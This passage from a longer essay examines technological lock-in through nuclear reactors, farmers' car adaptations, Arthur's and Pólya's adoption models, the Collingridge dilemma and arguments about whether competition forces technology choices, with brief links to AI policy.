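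The United States had a similar case to Zwentendorf at Shoreham, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every reactor to have a workable evacuation plan before it could run at full power, which gave Suffolk County a veto over Shoreham. In 1983 the county declared that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning, and New York State supported it. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than 5 billion dollars, but in 1989 it agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar.

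### Farmers who turned cars into engines

Users can also change a design after it has settled, sometimes without anyone's permission. By 1909 manufacturers had largely agreed on a large car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, show how farmers in the United States then reopened the question of what a car was for.

Many rural people at first opposed cars, which frightened horses and killed chickens. Between about 1902 and 1909, farmers stoned or shot at motorists, dug ditches across roads and spread glass on them. This campaign faded once manufacturers offered cheaper cars that could cope with bad roads, above all the Ford Model T of 1908. By 1920, about 30 percent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 percent of other households.

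Farmers also used car engines to power other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of a farm newspaper to raise the car's back axle off the ground and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others ran washing machines this way. Nearly all the people who adapted cars were men, who usually did the mechanical work on farms, so users were not equally able to change the car.

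Six of the seven manufacturers that answered a survey in 1906 firmly opposed the practice, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gears that let the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. From 1912, smaller firms sold kits for taking power from a car, including one for 35 dollars that avoided the differential. At least 22 companies offered kits that turned a car into a tractor, at prices from 97.50 to 350 dollars.

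Ford was friendlier at first, and its magazine published pictures of Model Ts being used to saw wood. Its attitude changed as it developed its own trucks and tractors. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned that such alterations would void an owner's warranty. That year a tractor manufacturers' association asked the wartime government to ban tractor kits.

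Despite the threats, one firm was still advertising the kits in 1940. Purpose-built machines did more to end the use of cars for farm work. By the early 1950s farmers had begun to buy tractors and pickup trucks in large numbers and had stopped using their cars this way. Kline and Pinch argue that manufacturers developed these machines partly in response to what farmers had been doing. This seems right for the pickup truck, which did a job farmers were already using their cars for. The case is weaker for the tractor, since heavy tractors already existed and Ford was designing a lighter one by 1908.

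Farmers had more influence per dollar than any campaigner against nuclear power, because they needed only a belt and a jack to change what their own cars could do. But they changed the standard car very little, and their lasting influence was on which other machines manufacturers decided to sell.

### Can another reactor replace light water?

Replacing a design that has won is a different task from adding to it. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hultén, 1996) lists six possible ways to do it: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. Its example was the electric car, which looked like a failure at the time. Better batteries and government rules and subsidies have since helped electric cars spread. More than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids.

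Repeated crises have not pushed reactor buyers towards other types. Park (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer type even after severe accidents. A rival design benefits from a crisis only if it is ready for sale and the public sees it as different.

Regulation has worked against other reactor designs for much of this history. Nuclear Engineering International says that safety rules developed alongside light water reactors, and that the detailed American rules are especially hard to adapt. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* reported in 2018 that a company developing a molten salt reactor, which uses melted salt instead of water to carry heat, expected certification and licensing to take at least ten years.

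Getting permission to build has since become faster. In December 2023 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt, after a review of about two years. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's application. Each company needs a further licence to operate its reactor, so the ten-year estimate may still prove accurate for the whole process, but the rules no longer keep companies from starting to build other kinds of reactor.

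Fuel is now at least as large an obstacle. Cowan and Hultén stress that other industries can help lock in a technology, and uranium enrichment is an example. Light water reactors normally use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, and the world's enrichment plants were developed to supply it. TerraPower's reactor and several others need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Russia was the only commercial supplier of this fuel when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and TerraPower then postponed its reactor by at least two years. By mid-2025 the American company Centrus had produced about 900 kilograms. The Department of Energy had estimated that developers would need more than 40 tonnes by 2030.

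Niche markets look more promising. Nuclear Engineering International suggests industrial heat, desalination and remote power as uses where developers could prove a new reactor before it competes to supply ordinary electricity. The developer X-energy applied in 2025 to build gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas, which needs high-temperature steam as well as electricity. Google has agreed to buy power from Kairos's later reactors for its data centres. Buyers like these may pay extra for a reliable supply, much as the navy did when it chose the reactor for its submarines.

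China has gone further because the state can pay for reactors and fuel together. Its gas-cooled station at Shidao Bay, with two small reactors producing about 200 megawatts in total, entered commercial operation in December 2023, eleven years after construction began. A Chinese factory makes its fuel. In tests at the station, engineers cut off the active cooling and the reactors cooled down by themselves, which is the kind of scientific result on Cowan and Hultén's list. China also has an experimental molten salt reactor in the Gobi Desert. In November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that it had converted thorium into uranium fuel there.

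Nearly all the reactors under construction in China in 2025 were pressurised water reactors, a type of light water reactor, but the government has also kept supporting other types, as the most successful countries did in the 1950s and 1960s. Understanding Society treats the molten salt reactor as a safer and cheaper design that lock-in held back, and says engineers can readily solve its problems. That is too optimistic, because hot salt corrodes metal and, in designs with fuel dissolved in the salt, carries radioactive material through the pumps and pipes. Only years of operating rival reactors at full size will show how much of light water's lead comes from lock-in and how much from the rivals' own faults.

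### How late each kind of influence worked

Adding safeguards was the change that could be made latest at a reasonable price. Soviet engineers greatly improved the safety of RBMK reactors that had been running since the 1970s, and American regulators required retrofits at plants they had already licensed. Owners and their customers paid more for electricity but kept the power stations. However, safeguards could not remove dangers built into the basic design, such as the RBMK's use of graphite.

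A veto can come just as late, but the loss grows with every year of construction. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, before anyone had built a plant there, so the country had little to write off, whereas Austria wrote off a completed plant. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while they could still produce electricity, so it gave up working plants as well as the money spent on them.

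Changing the direction of reactor development is now the most expensive and least certain kind of influence. It cost least in the early 1950s, when Rickover and the AEC were choosing what to develop. The American government has offered up to 2 billion dollars towards TerraPower's first plant alone, and no new type has yet taken a significant share of the market from light-water reactors. Late changes were cheaper in the electricity grid, where the rotary converter and the 1978 law let newcomers use the existing wires. A new type of reactor can use those wires too, but it also needs its own fuel supply, trained operators and safety record.

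## How fast does influence fall, and when is it worth waiting to learn more?

Reactors, grids and bicycles all became harder to redirect as they spread, but their histories do not show how quickly outsiders lost their influence. That influence may have declined gradually, so that later efforts achieved less, or it may have ended at a particular point, after which the same efforts would have achieved nothing. Simple mathematical models describe both patterns. They also help with the harder problem of deciding whether to act early on poor information or wait for better information.

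### A contest that ends at a barrier

The economist Brian Arthur modeled the sudden version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new designs, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately and can't switch later. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but nobody can predict the order they will arrive in. Both designs have increasing returns, meaning that each sale of a design makes it more valuable to later buyers.

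Arthur uses letters for the payoffs, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose every buyer values their preferred design 10 more than the other, and every earlier sale of a design adds 2 to its value. The outcome then depends on A's lead, which is the number of people who have bought A minus the number who have bought B. While the lead is small, buyers follow their own taste, so each purchase moves the lead up or down by one at random, a pattern called a *random walk*.

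When A is 5 ahead, its popularity is worth 10, which cancels the preference of somebody who likes B, though we assume that person still buys B. At a lead of 6, A's popularity is worth 12, and even people who like B buy A. From then on everyone buys A, because each sale increases its lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets 6 ahead. Arthur calls these two limits absorbing barriers, because a random walk that touches one cannot leave it.

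From an even start, one design reaches its barrier, a lead of 6, after an average of 36 sales, the square of that lead. Individual contests vary. One in 32 ends with the sixth sale because the first six buyers all prefer the same design, and about one in 25 is still undecided after a hundred sales. Contests last longer if people care more about the difference between the designs or gain less from other people's choices. In the version Puffert sets out, the preference is worth 2 and each sale adds only 0.1. A design then needs a lead of more than 20, which takes 441 sales on average.

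In this model, an outsider's influence stays constant until one design reaches its barrier, then drops to zero. When the designs are level, each has an even chance of winning, and every step of A's lead adds one twelfth to A's chance. Persuading one person to buy A instead of B moves the lead by two steps, so it adds one sixth, whether it happens after two sales or two hundred.

Arthur formalizes this by calling an outcome *flexible* if an arbitrarily small change in the payoff of one design, made at any stage, can affect how many people choose each design later. Flexibility is thus a strict version of leverage. Markets with diminishing returns have it, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. A small tax or subsidy therefore always affects somebody's choice. When returns are increasing, the market loses this flexibility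 at the barrier.

The definition covers only small interventions, so it is narrower than the everyday idea of influence. If payoffs never changed with adoption, a tiny subsidy would have no effect at any time, because it could not outweigh anyone's preference for one technology over the other. Arthur counts that market as inflexible too, although no technology has locked in and a subsidy of 11 would lead everyone to choose the subsidised one.

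### Paying people to choose the loser

Once A has passed its barrier, anyone who wants B to survive has to pay buyers to choose it. The table uses the same numbers as before, and each payment has to be slightly more than the figure shown.

| A's lead | B's chance of winning without help | Payment to a buyer who likes B | Payment to a buyer who likes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 10 |
| 3 | 25% | none | 16 |
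| 5 | 8% | none | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 50 | 0 | 90 | 110 |

Just after A's lead crosses the barrier, a late effort is still cheap. A payment of just over 2 persuades a buyer who prefers B to choose it. If that buyer is the next to arrive, A's lead falls to 5 and the contest reopens, though B then has only a one in twelve chance of winning. Each further sale of A raises the payment needed per buyer by 2. At a lead of 50 it is 90, nine times the strength of the buyer's preference for B.

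If everyone who buys A gets a modest subsidy of 2 from the beginning, A needs a lead of only 5 to win and B needs 7, so A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 58 percent. The same subsidy offered to buyers of B once A was 7 ahead would not change any buyer's decision.

Arthur warns that a government trying to restore a balance between two such designs is on a razor's edge. In the example, no level of subsidy keeps both designs in the market for good. When A is 50 ahead, a standing payment of 88 for choosing B changes nothing. A payment of 112 persuades every new buyer to choose B and, if the government keeps it up, eventually drives out A. A payment of exactly 100 restarts the original contest, with even odds and the same two possible outcomes.

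Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite among the designs to tilt the market towards it from the start. General Electric and Westinghouse did something like this when they sold their early reactors at a loss. The advice is less useful to a government that does not yet know which design to favour.

Simulations suggest that lock-in is hard to reverse even when the payoffs change a great deal. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff report in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009) that changing the strength of the popularity effect by orders of magnitude was unlikely to break a lock-in. When they forced a break, the market usually locked in to the other design. They argue that a third influence besides the market and the technology, possibly government policy, can break a lock-in. But they support this with equations borrowed from biology and chemistry and do not test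 it on any particular market, so their argument shows only that escape is possible in principle.

The barrier is not inevitable either. Both designs can survive if the benefits of adoption run out after a while, or if buyers' circumstances differ enough. Arthur describes how two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could spin a wider range of cotton grades, so manufacturers chose according to the cotton they could get.

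### A decline without a barrier

A much older model, the Pólya urn, produces the gradual pattern. An urn starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball stands for an adopter, and each new adopter copies an earlier one picked at random.

The share of red balls jumps about at first and then settles. Starting from one ball of each colour, it may settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and every value is equally likely. At any moment, though, the expected final share is simply the present share, so it is easy to work out what one extra red ball is worth:

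- with 2 balls in the urn, it raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 66.7 percent, a gain of 16.7 percentage points
- with 100 balls, half of them red, the gain is 0.5 points
- with 10,000 balls, half of them red, it is 0.005 points.

Influence in this model is very nearly inversely proportional to the number of adopters. Raising red's expected share by one percentage point takes about two extra red balls when the urn holds 100 and about 200 when it holds 10,000. The effect of chance also shrinks as the urn fills, but more slowly. If the urn holds 100 balls, evenly divided, red's final share has roughly a two in three chance of being within 5 percentage points of half. With 10,000 balls, it has the same chance of being within half a percentage point.

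In both models, a single adopter is worth about a sixth at the start, but the models differ on what a late campaign can achieve. In the urn model, a late campaign always has some effect, and enough money can make up for the delay. In Arthur's market, a late campaign has no effect if it is underfunded, and influence can hold steady until it ends, which gives an observer no warning.

Real markets probably come closest to Arthur's where users have to be compatible with one another, as railways do, or generators on one network. The urn is a better model where people mostly copy what they see but could manage well with something else. Recumbent bicycles, for instance, have kept a small following, and their riders don't need anyone else to ride one.

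In Arthur's model, one practical sign of a barrier is that people who prefer the losing design start choosing the winner. Railway engineers who preferred a broader gauge but built to the standard one had reached that point. Sales figures alone would not show this change, because a lead of 5 looks almost the same as a lead of 6.

Neither model includes learning which design is better, the main feature of Cowan's slot-machine model. Arthur's buyers know exactly what they are getting. They lock in to a design because of one another's choices, so giving individual buyers better information would not prevent lock-in.

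### Is harmful lock-in rare?

In the example so far, nothing makes the winning design worse than the losing one, since half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. In Arthur's second version, for which Puffert gives figures, the losing design would have brought higher total payoffs once enough people had adopted it. Design A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each sale, while design B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 90 people have bought A, it is worth 19 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had bought it instead.

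Liebowitz and Margolis, the critics of the QWERTY story, objected that this outcome depends on assuming that nobody looks ahead and nobody owns B. If a company owned B and could see what it would become, it could sell below cost at first and raise the price later.

Their objection holds up well in the example. To match A from the start, the company would have to give its first 20 buyers about 63 in total. After that B is worth more than A, so the company could charge the next 20 or so buyers for the difference and recover the whole 63. Such a product ought to attract investors.

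Liebowitz and Margolis divided dependence on past choices into three degrees. In the first, the outcome is as good as any other. In the second, the outcome turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have foreseen this, or switching would now cost too much. In the third, people are stuck with a worse outcome even though they could profitably fix it. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a market failure, doubt that it happens often, and say that nobody has demonstrated a case.

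Paul David argued in reply, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), that the third category is almost empty by definition. If everyone could gain from a change even after paying all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to agree, rational people would already have made it. Such a situation could hardly last, so finding no examples of it is unsurprising.

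David also points out that the cost of escaping is partly a result of the earlier choice. In the example, rescuing B costs about 63 if the company acts before anyone has bought A, but about 207 if it acts after 50 people have. If the rescue would bring benefits of 150, letting A win is a mistake before the first sale, even though keeping A is efficient after 50 sales by Liebowitz and Margolis's reckoning. Both judgments are correct, but a person deciding when to act needs the first one.

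People also patch bad arrangements, so the harm rarely grows large enough to look like a disaster. David's example is the millennium bug, the expected failure of programs that stored years as two digits. Companies spent huge sums on repairs before 2000, and part of what they recorded as investment was the delayed cost of an old decision. A lock-in can do harm even if people eventually escape it. Microwave transmission began to undermine the American telephone monopoly in the 1950s, but the monopoly had already lasted a long time.

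The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it worthwhile to install a better keyboard. She also thought that even the 300 billion dollars David cited for the millennium bug was small on a world scale. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) replies that the typists example is irrelevant, because switching may not pay for one company today even if everyone would have been better off on the other path. David adds that sceptics have not shown that the losses are small, just as others have not shown that they are large.

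That is fair, but it leaves the size of the losses unknown, which weakens the case for governments to act on them. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, found a later restatement of David's case surprisingly weak and noted that critics had disputed the examples of the keyboard, the video recorder and the choice between alternating and direct current.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about ordinary products, where a seller can profit from being right. Their remedy works much less well when the people who benefit will never be customers. No bicycle maker could have recovered a subsidy from villagers who wanted quieter roads, and no generator company in 1895 could have charged the people of Tokyo for preventing a power shortage in 2011. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also found that foresight can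 make lock-in worse, because buyers who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it sooner.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People who act early can change a technology more easily, but they know less about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem the subject of a 1980 book. He argued that people at first do not know enough about a technology's harms to justify changing it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

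Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted what leaded petrol and exhaust fumes would do. By the time people understood these effects, roads, suburbs and industries had been built around cars.

New technologies keep changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, argues that their effects become evident only as people build, use and expand them. In Arthur's model, every adoption brings the barrier closer on average, but people also learn about the design through adoption. Holding a technology back therefore keeps the choice open but slows the learning needed to choose well.

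Collingridge's answer to the problem was to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to put right. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The bicycle had almost none of these. Collingridge applied them to prefabricated tower blocks, irrigation schemes, the space shuttle and nuclear power.

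Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which people in an industry fail to see their own mistakes. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers then use the extra electricity, and this growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast. A smaller or more varied system looks riskier than it is, because nobody has tried one.

Collingridge's remedy has drawbacks, and the philosopher Marvin Croy thought Collingridge had no way to say when they were worth accepting. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Croy argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor or correct it. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be trivial. Croy proposes, more modestly, that developers make sure some of the options they pursue are easy to correct, without insisting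 that all of them are. He also points out that complete ignorance is unusual. People in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of an electric car than people in 1908 could about those of a petrol car.

Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge and complain that most writers who cite the dilemma ignore his remedies. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions. Genus and Stirling's main criticism is that he did not explain how to identify these people in advance or how to give them real influence when others have more money and authority. He also paid little attention to the institutions that would have to do this.

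He hoped that different interest groups, each holding a veto, would learn together by trial and error. The London councils that blocked large power stations give some reason to doubt this. A mistake with any one small station cost little, but the councils used their veto mainly to protect their own supply.

### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose a government faces two designs, one worth 100 to the public and the other worth nothing, and everyone will know which is which in a few years. The government can study the designs and choose now, which costs 5 and gives it a 60 percent chance of being right. Or it can let the market settle on a default design, which is right half the time. If the default proves wrong, switching costs 60.

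| Course of action | Average result |
|---|---|
| Choose now, with no possibility of switching | 55 |
| Wait, and switch for 60 if the default is wrong | 70 |
| Choose now, and switch for 60 if the choice is wrong | 71 |
| Choose now, and pay 10 to keep the cost of switching at 20 | 77 |
| Wait, and pay 10 now to keep the cost of switching at 20 | 80 |

Choosing permanently now yields an average of 55, which is 60 percent of 100 minus 5 for the study. Waiting yields an average of 70, because it gives 100 half the time and 40 the other half, when the government pays 60 to switch to the right design late. Waiting is therefore better by 15, even though the government's guess is better than the default. Choosing now becomes better only if the cost of switching rises above 90.

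If the early choice can instead be reversed on the same terms, choosing now is worth 71, slightly more than waiting. An early guess that is better than chance saves some switching later, and at these prices the saving just covers the cost of the study. Much of the usual case for waiting therefore rests on the assumption that early decisions are permanent. That is true of some decisions, such as building a power station, but may not be true of a standard with a review date.

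The best result in the table comes from following Collingridge's advice and spending 10 to make a later change cheaper. This gives 100 half the time and 80 the other half, an average of 90, or 80 after subtracting the 10. The government could pay up to 19 for the same protection and still do better than with any option that lacks it.

Croy's objection applies here too. Spending the 10 on cheap switching is worthwhile only if the default has more than a one in four chance of being wrong. If the chance is one in ten, plain waiting is worth 94, and paying for cheap switching lowers that to 88. So the government still needs a rough estimate of how likely a mistake is, but it doesn't need to know what the mistake will be.

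The calculation assumes that researchers will find the truth in time and that people will believe it. Genus and Stirling describe a case where this failed. In the 1930s a single scientist, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and the safe exposure limit based on his findings turned out to be wrong. For many years, no one produced the evidence that would have justified changing it. Waiting is useful only if several people are studying the question independently, and they may need public funding to continue.

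### Narrow windows and blind giants

David applied these ideas to governments in a 1987 essay on technical standards. He used the term "narrow window" for the usually short period in which a small intervention can decide which design wins. He called government agencies "blind giants" because they have the most power during this period but know the least. Intervening forcefully with so little knowledge also creates "angry orphans", people left with equipment for a design that the government helped to defeat.

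He did not conclude that governments should pick the winner. A later paper on telecommunications, *Standards, trade and competition in the emerging Global information Infrastructure environment* (David and Steinmueller, 1996), concludes that officials most likely could not improve matters by imposing a standard. They would need to know how much useful variety the standard would suppress, and early on they have little basis for an estimate. The paper mentions the North American television standard as one that turned out to suppress a lot of useful variety. Large companies may also abandon a public network if they dislike the standard officials choose for it.

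David recommends instead that governments try to keep a market from settling on one design before people have learned enough, and spend money on learning in the meantime. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more it is worth spending on information beforehand. He accepts that delay hurts people who could be using the technology now, and says that how long to wait depends on how fast new knowledge is coming in. If little more is likely to be learned for a decade, there is little reason to wait.

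There are several ways to do this, and most of them appear in the earlier cases. A government can pay for trials of the design that is behind, as the countries with the most successful reactor programmes did. Arthur also suggests this, because no single buyer has a reason to pay for an experiment that benefits later buyers. But he warns that exploring many unknown paths is expensive and that the eventual returns are hard to judge. A gateway technology can make it less expensive to switch later, as the rotary converter did for owners of direct-current equipment.

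Delay can also accidentally determine which design wins. In Arthur's market, a government that stopped all sales for a year would leave the lead unchanged and lose only time. If it stopped only some buyers, or only those in one country, the others would keep buying and the lead would keep changing. Britain's electricity board, for example, asked for American reactors only after buyers elsewhere had largely settled on a design. A government that wants to keep the choice of design open for an internationally traded technology needs either a very large share of the buyers or the agreement of other governments.

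### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the same problem in AI policy as an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove unnecessary or useless. If they wait for strong evidence, a risk may arrive before they are ready, particularly if AI systems' abilities improve in sudden jumps.

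In Collingridge's account, the car became harder to change over decades, and people could see it happening. The evidence dilemma adds the possibility that the chance to correct a mistake ends abruptly, perhaps before the evidence comes in. In the example above, waiting is better than an irreversible early choice if there is less than a 75 percent chance that switching becomes impossible before anyone knows which design is right. A reversible early choice is better than waiting whatever that chance is, because it starts from a better guess than the default.

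The 75 percent figure comes from invented payoffs in which the worst result is a worthless design. The case for acting early would be much stronger if the wrong design could do serious damage and a study done now could cut the chance of getting it from a half to, say, a tenth. The value of early action depends mostly on how much better an early guess can be than the default, which varies between safety-relevant features.

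The report described two ways of easing the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on specific measures that take effect when specified warning signs appear. This shortens the time between learning of a problem and acting on it, because less time is spent arguing about what to do. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. This addresses a part of Collingridge's dilemma that waiting alone cannot fix, because some of the learning happens before adoption instead of through it. Tests before release cannot reveal effects that appear only when millions of people use a system, as smog did with cars.

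## Does competition leave society any choice of direction?

Deciding when to act on a technology matters only if a society has a real choice, and a country with rivals may not have one. If it rejects a powerful technology, it can lose wealth or territory to a neighbour that adopts it, and it may later have to adopt the technology anyway.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument in a 2015 article on *technological determinism*, a family of views that emphasise how much technology follows its own course and shapes society. He restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. By then he was directing safety and governance work at the AI company Google DeepMind.

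### Ripples and tides

Dafoe starts from a disagreement among scholars. Researchers who study one device closely usually conclude that people's ideas and decisions shaped it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, similarly says that historians who have looked closely at the origins of technologies generally see them as social products, open to democratic control. Researchers who compare many societies over centuries are more likely to find trends that nobody seems to control, such as faster transport, more durable materials, and complex technologies coming after simpler ones. People would not have chosen some of these trends. Farming, for instance, probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

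Dafoe thinks both groups are right, but about different scales. Wind and thrown stones explain ripples on the sea, while the moon explains the tides. Someone who studied only ripples would be wrong to dismiss the tides for lacking a visible cause.

Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition causes the long-run trends. A group that is left alone can use or ignore a new technology as it likes. But every group needs resources to sustain and spread its way of life, so sooner or later it meets others that want the same resources. If one group has become richer or stronger by adopting the technology, the rest have to adopt it too or fall behind. Over a long enough period, the societies that remain are those that use the more effective technologies, whatever their members would have preferred.

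Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. In his account, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country forgot how. That is exaggerated, because Japanese armouries and villages kept many matchlocks throughout the period, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Japan had to change once foreigners with better weapons could reach it.

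The argument holds only under certain conditions. Dafoe's main condition is scale, because competition constrains many societies over centuries much more than it constrains one device over a few years. He also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. The mechanism itself also requires that the technology make a large difference to wealth or military strength, that at least one rival adopt it, and that this rival be able to reach the others. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the sea had given Japan extra time. Finally, "effective" has to mean more than "won in the end", or the argument is true by definition.

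### How long a worse choice can last

Compound growth gives a rough idea of how long a country can keep a poor technology before it falls far behind its competitors. Suppose two countries start equally rich and one grows by 2 percent a year. If a poor choice of technology holds the other to 1.5 percent, it takes about 141 years for the first country to become twice as rich. If the rates are 5 percent and 2 percent, it takes 24 years. If the poor choice wastes 1 percent of income every year without slowing growth, the gap stays at 1 percent.

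A country that fails to industrialise may therefore suffer for it within a generation, while one with an inconvenient technical standard may never notice any harm. If the technology is a weapon, war can drastically shorten the time before the harm is felt.

Rivalry between states put almost no pressure on the bicycle, because no country's survival depended on its design. Racing authorities could exclude the recumbent in 1934 without any country falling behind. Yet the same design won in several countries, because makers competed for similar customers and could copy one another. A shared design is therefore not, by itself, evidence that rivalry between states forced countries to adopt it. Competition between firms also rewards what buyers want, which is one way social groups influenced the bicycle.

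Dafoe cites British electricity as an example. London's small stations suited a political belief in local control, and they lasted until they became too expensive. In the interview he dates the change to the Second World War, but in his 2015 article he dates it to the First, which fits better because Parliament created the central electricity board in 1926. Even so, the councils had by then kept an expensive system going for 44 years after the 1882 law, in one of the richest countries in the world.

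Competition also affected some features of the grid much more than others. It favoured larger systems everywhere but left countries free to choose who owned them. Japan kept its two grid frequencies through the Second World War and its rise to become one of the world's largest economies. The converters and lines now under construction to link the two areas cost about 0.03 percent of one year's national output. The split did real harm in 2011, but never enough to give a foreign rival an advantage.

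### Did Cold War rivalry choose the best reactor?

In 1953 American officials chose the navy's reactor design because it was closest to being ready, and they wanted a working power station before the Soviet Union could claim the lead. Competition can weed out worse designs only if somebody tries several and compares the results. The reactor may therefore not support Dafoe's argument, even though the argument ought to fit reactors better than bicycles or grids, because governments treated reactors as a matter of national strength.

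Dafoe's partial answer is what he calls *vicarious selection*. Aircraft engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane to see which ones crash. Governments and companies can likewise imagine how a competition would go and choose accordingly, but their choice is only as good as the substitute test. The navy had a good test for submarine reactors, since it tried two types at sea, and rivalry led to a good design. For power stations, engineers had only conflicting estimates of which type was cheapest, so rivalry favored the earliest reactor available.

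Later competition barely tested that choice. Canada and Britain ran other types of reactor for decades without any obvious loss of wealth or security. A short race favours whatever design is ready, because slower designs need time and continued funding to have a chance of catching up.

It is also hard to tell a real race from the belief in one. Dafoe admits that the same behaviour can look like a response to competition or the product of an ideology of national greatness. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences. The officials of 1953 acted on their fear of a Soviet lead, and nobody knows whether a delay of a few years would have weakened the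 United States.

### Technologies that countries delayed or abandoned

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects evidence that societies have had more choice than people tend to assume. It separates technologies that arrived late from those that people deliberately gave up. The late ones include the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving in 1733 after people had been weaving for some five thousand years, and mechanical sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned ones include radioactive "death dust" weapons, a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

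Some of these cases are weak evidence about whether society had a choice. Apparently nobody had thought of the flying shuttle before 1733, so the long wait for it was not a result of restraint. Poor batteries explain why American drivers gave up electric cars at least as well as Maas's suggestion that petrol cars seemed more masculine.

The weapons cases matter most because rivalry should leave states the least freedom over weapons. Most of the states that considered nuclear weapons did without them and kept their independence, which is not what one would expect from a simple version of Dafoe's argument. However, many of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and a 10-gigaton bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. Biological weapons are a harder case for determinists. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 while the Soviet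 Union secretly expanded its own, and the United States did not lose the Cold War as a result. In each of these cases, though, the weapon offered less of an advantage than it seemed to. Maas's examples are much weaker evidence that a country will give up a technology when doing so would let a rival defeat it.

Some of the cases of restraint on Maas's list have also ended. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced one in 2018 and reported a long test flight in October 2025. The United States also dropped a plan for missile interceptors in orbit in 1993, then took up the idea again in 2025. In the early 1990s, an American defence agency stopped funding a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but this did not delay anyone's work for long. The treaty against using weather as a weapon has lasted better.

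Maas has put the full list at about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need much more study. The true number may be higher, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. But the list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the times when countries were similarly tempted to develop a technology and did so. Maas doesn't claim that the record is a blueprint for AI. Restraint was easier where development took a long time without producing anything profitable along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

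Maas extends the argument to much earlier societies in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, a city that flourished near present-day St. Louis about a thousand years ago, dominated its region without writing. A determinist may reply that only societies heading toward industrialization count. Maas objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since any society that developed differently is excluded for that reason. The objection is good, but Cahokia is still a weak example because people left it before Europeans arrived. Its history shows how far a society could get without writing, but very little about how it would have fared against one that had it.

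### Profitable technologies that people resisted

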